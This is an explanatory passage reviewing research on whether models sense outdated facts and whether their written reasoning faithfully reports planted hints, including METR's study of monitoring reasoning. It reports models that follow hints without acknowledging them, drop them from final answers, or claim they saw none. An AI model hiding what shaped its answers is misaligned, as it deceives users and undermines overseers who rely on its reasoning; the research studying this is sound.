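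*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models are less confident about facts that have changed. It used 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and company owners, and six fairly small open models whose training ended between September 2022 and June 2024. Methods based on the models' uncertainty or on signs of correctness were close to useless for telling changed facts from unchanged ones, with AUCs of 0.49 to 0.57. This makes sense, because a model that learned thoroughly in 2022 who coached a team does not become less confident when the team later changes coach.

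The researchers had more success with a probe, a small linear classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. Trained on examples of changed and unchanged facts, it reached AUCs of 0.83 to 0.95 on facts outside its training set. They also gave the same questions to pairs of models, one trained before a change and one after. The probe's score was higher for the older model at least 97.5% of the time.

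Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the models encode whether a fact has changed since training. That can't be literally true, because the probe's score is the same whether a coach later keeps his job or loses it, as with the lender's two futures. The probe more likely detects which kinds of facts tend to change, or how recent the model's information about them is. An assistant could still use the probe to decide when to look something up. But someone has to collect a list of changed facts to train the probe, so it needs outcomes, as loss attributions do.

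### Hints planted in a question

To test whether written reasoning is faithful, researchers need to know what influenced the answer, so they can add an influence to the question themselves. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The features shifted the models' answers, but the reasoning didn't mention them.

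Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the test to models trained to reason at length before answering. Young reports that the paper added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Further training that rewarded correct results raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off.

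Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each type of hint, always pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the answer it suggested. Then

faithfulness rate = (influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all influenced answers)

Written hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hints in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Bigger models didn't clearly acknowledge hints more often.

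These rates depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. Young used two methods. In one, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning had relied on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telling phrases, such as a mention of a professor, and three language models voted on the cases it couldn't settle.

| Hint | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and vote |
|---|---|---|
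| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion ranks second to last by one method and first by the other. Reasoning that mentions the professor and then argues independently for the same answer would pass the phrase search, but a stricter judge could decide it hides the professor's influence. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, compared with 39% in Anthropic's study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model, so the higher score isn't evidence that reasoning has become more faithful.

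Chance can also lower the rates, because adding any sentence to a question may change a few answers. If 2% switched to the hinted option for this reason, that would be about 120 of the 5,976 questions with the "earlier conversation" hint, or 18% of the 650 switches that Young counted. In those cases, reasoning that never mentions the hint would be faithful. The correction is too small to explain a rate of 35.5%, but researchers could measure it by replacing the hint with an irrelevant sentence.

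Users who see only the final answer learn much less than those who can also read the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, including parts that nobody would want to hide. Either way, the omission keeps the user from learning about the hint.

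*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models wrote that they saw no hints in a question, although the hints had demonstrably affected their answers. This is worse than leaving the hint out, because a reader who asked directly would have become more confident in a false explanation.

### When the answer needs the reasoning

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any explanation leaves things out, and an omission is different from a false statement. An omitted hint is a serious gap for someone looking for outside influence on the answer, but a minor one for someone checking a calculation.

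METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether reasoning becomes more informative when a model needs it to reach the answer. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* argues that the hints in the earlier experiments were too easy. A model can use "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so there is no strong reason to expect its written reasoning to mention the hint. The researchers also replaced multiple-choice questions, which a model can guess, with mathematics problems that have whole-number answers. They kept problems that a model failed in all ten attempts, so if it then solved one with a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

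Researchers wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One, in a programmer's note, gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002, so the model had to count the phrase's 54 characters and add to get 4,056. The researchers estimated how well each model could work out a clue without writing. They classed the clue as needing written reasoning if the model gave the right solution a probability of 1% or less.

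They examined 21,272 runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 with such clues, and found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of working it out. This is a looser standard than Young's. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that the numbers came from a dream, then works out 23, its reasoning passes because it shows the steps. Judged by the stricter standard of acknowledging the clue, the reasoning was still unreliable, even for hard clues.

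A reader can often detect the use of a clue anyway. METR gave another language model the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asked it whether the solution was genuine. It identified 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and correctly judged 96.2% of the others to be genuine. It detected about 99% even of the runs that used the easiest clues, which the reasoning often failed to acknowledge.

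The test made detection easier than it would be in many other tasks, because a correct answer to a problem that the model can't solve stands out without a proper derivation before it. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and acknowledges that this may have led them to mention clues more often. If 1% of 1,000 solutions relied on a clue, the detector would catch about 10 of them and wrongly flag about 38 others, so only about a fifth of its warnings would be right.

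Still, the result is good evidence for a limited use of written reasoning. METR accepts that one can't take all of a model's reasoning at face value, but asks whether it contains enough information to monitor the model in practice. The answer may differ between models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

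The usefulness of a model's written reasons also depends on the task. If a language model calculates an applicant's risk as 10 + 0.4 × 20 + 5 = 25, anyone can see that the result should be 23, because the calculation is in the written steps. But when a model names the pope, it can produce "Francis" directly from what it learned in training, and any reasoning it writes before the name may contain only other facts from the same year. A document that shows its date is more useful for detecting this kind of error than any reason the model writes.
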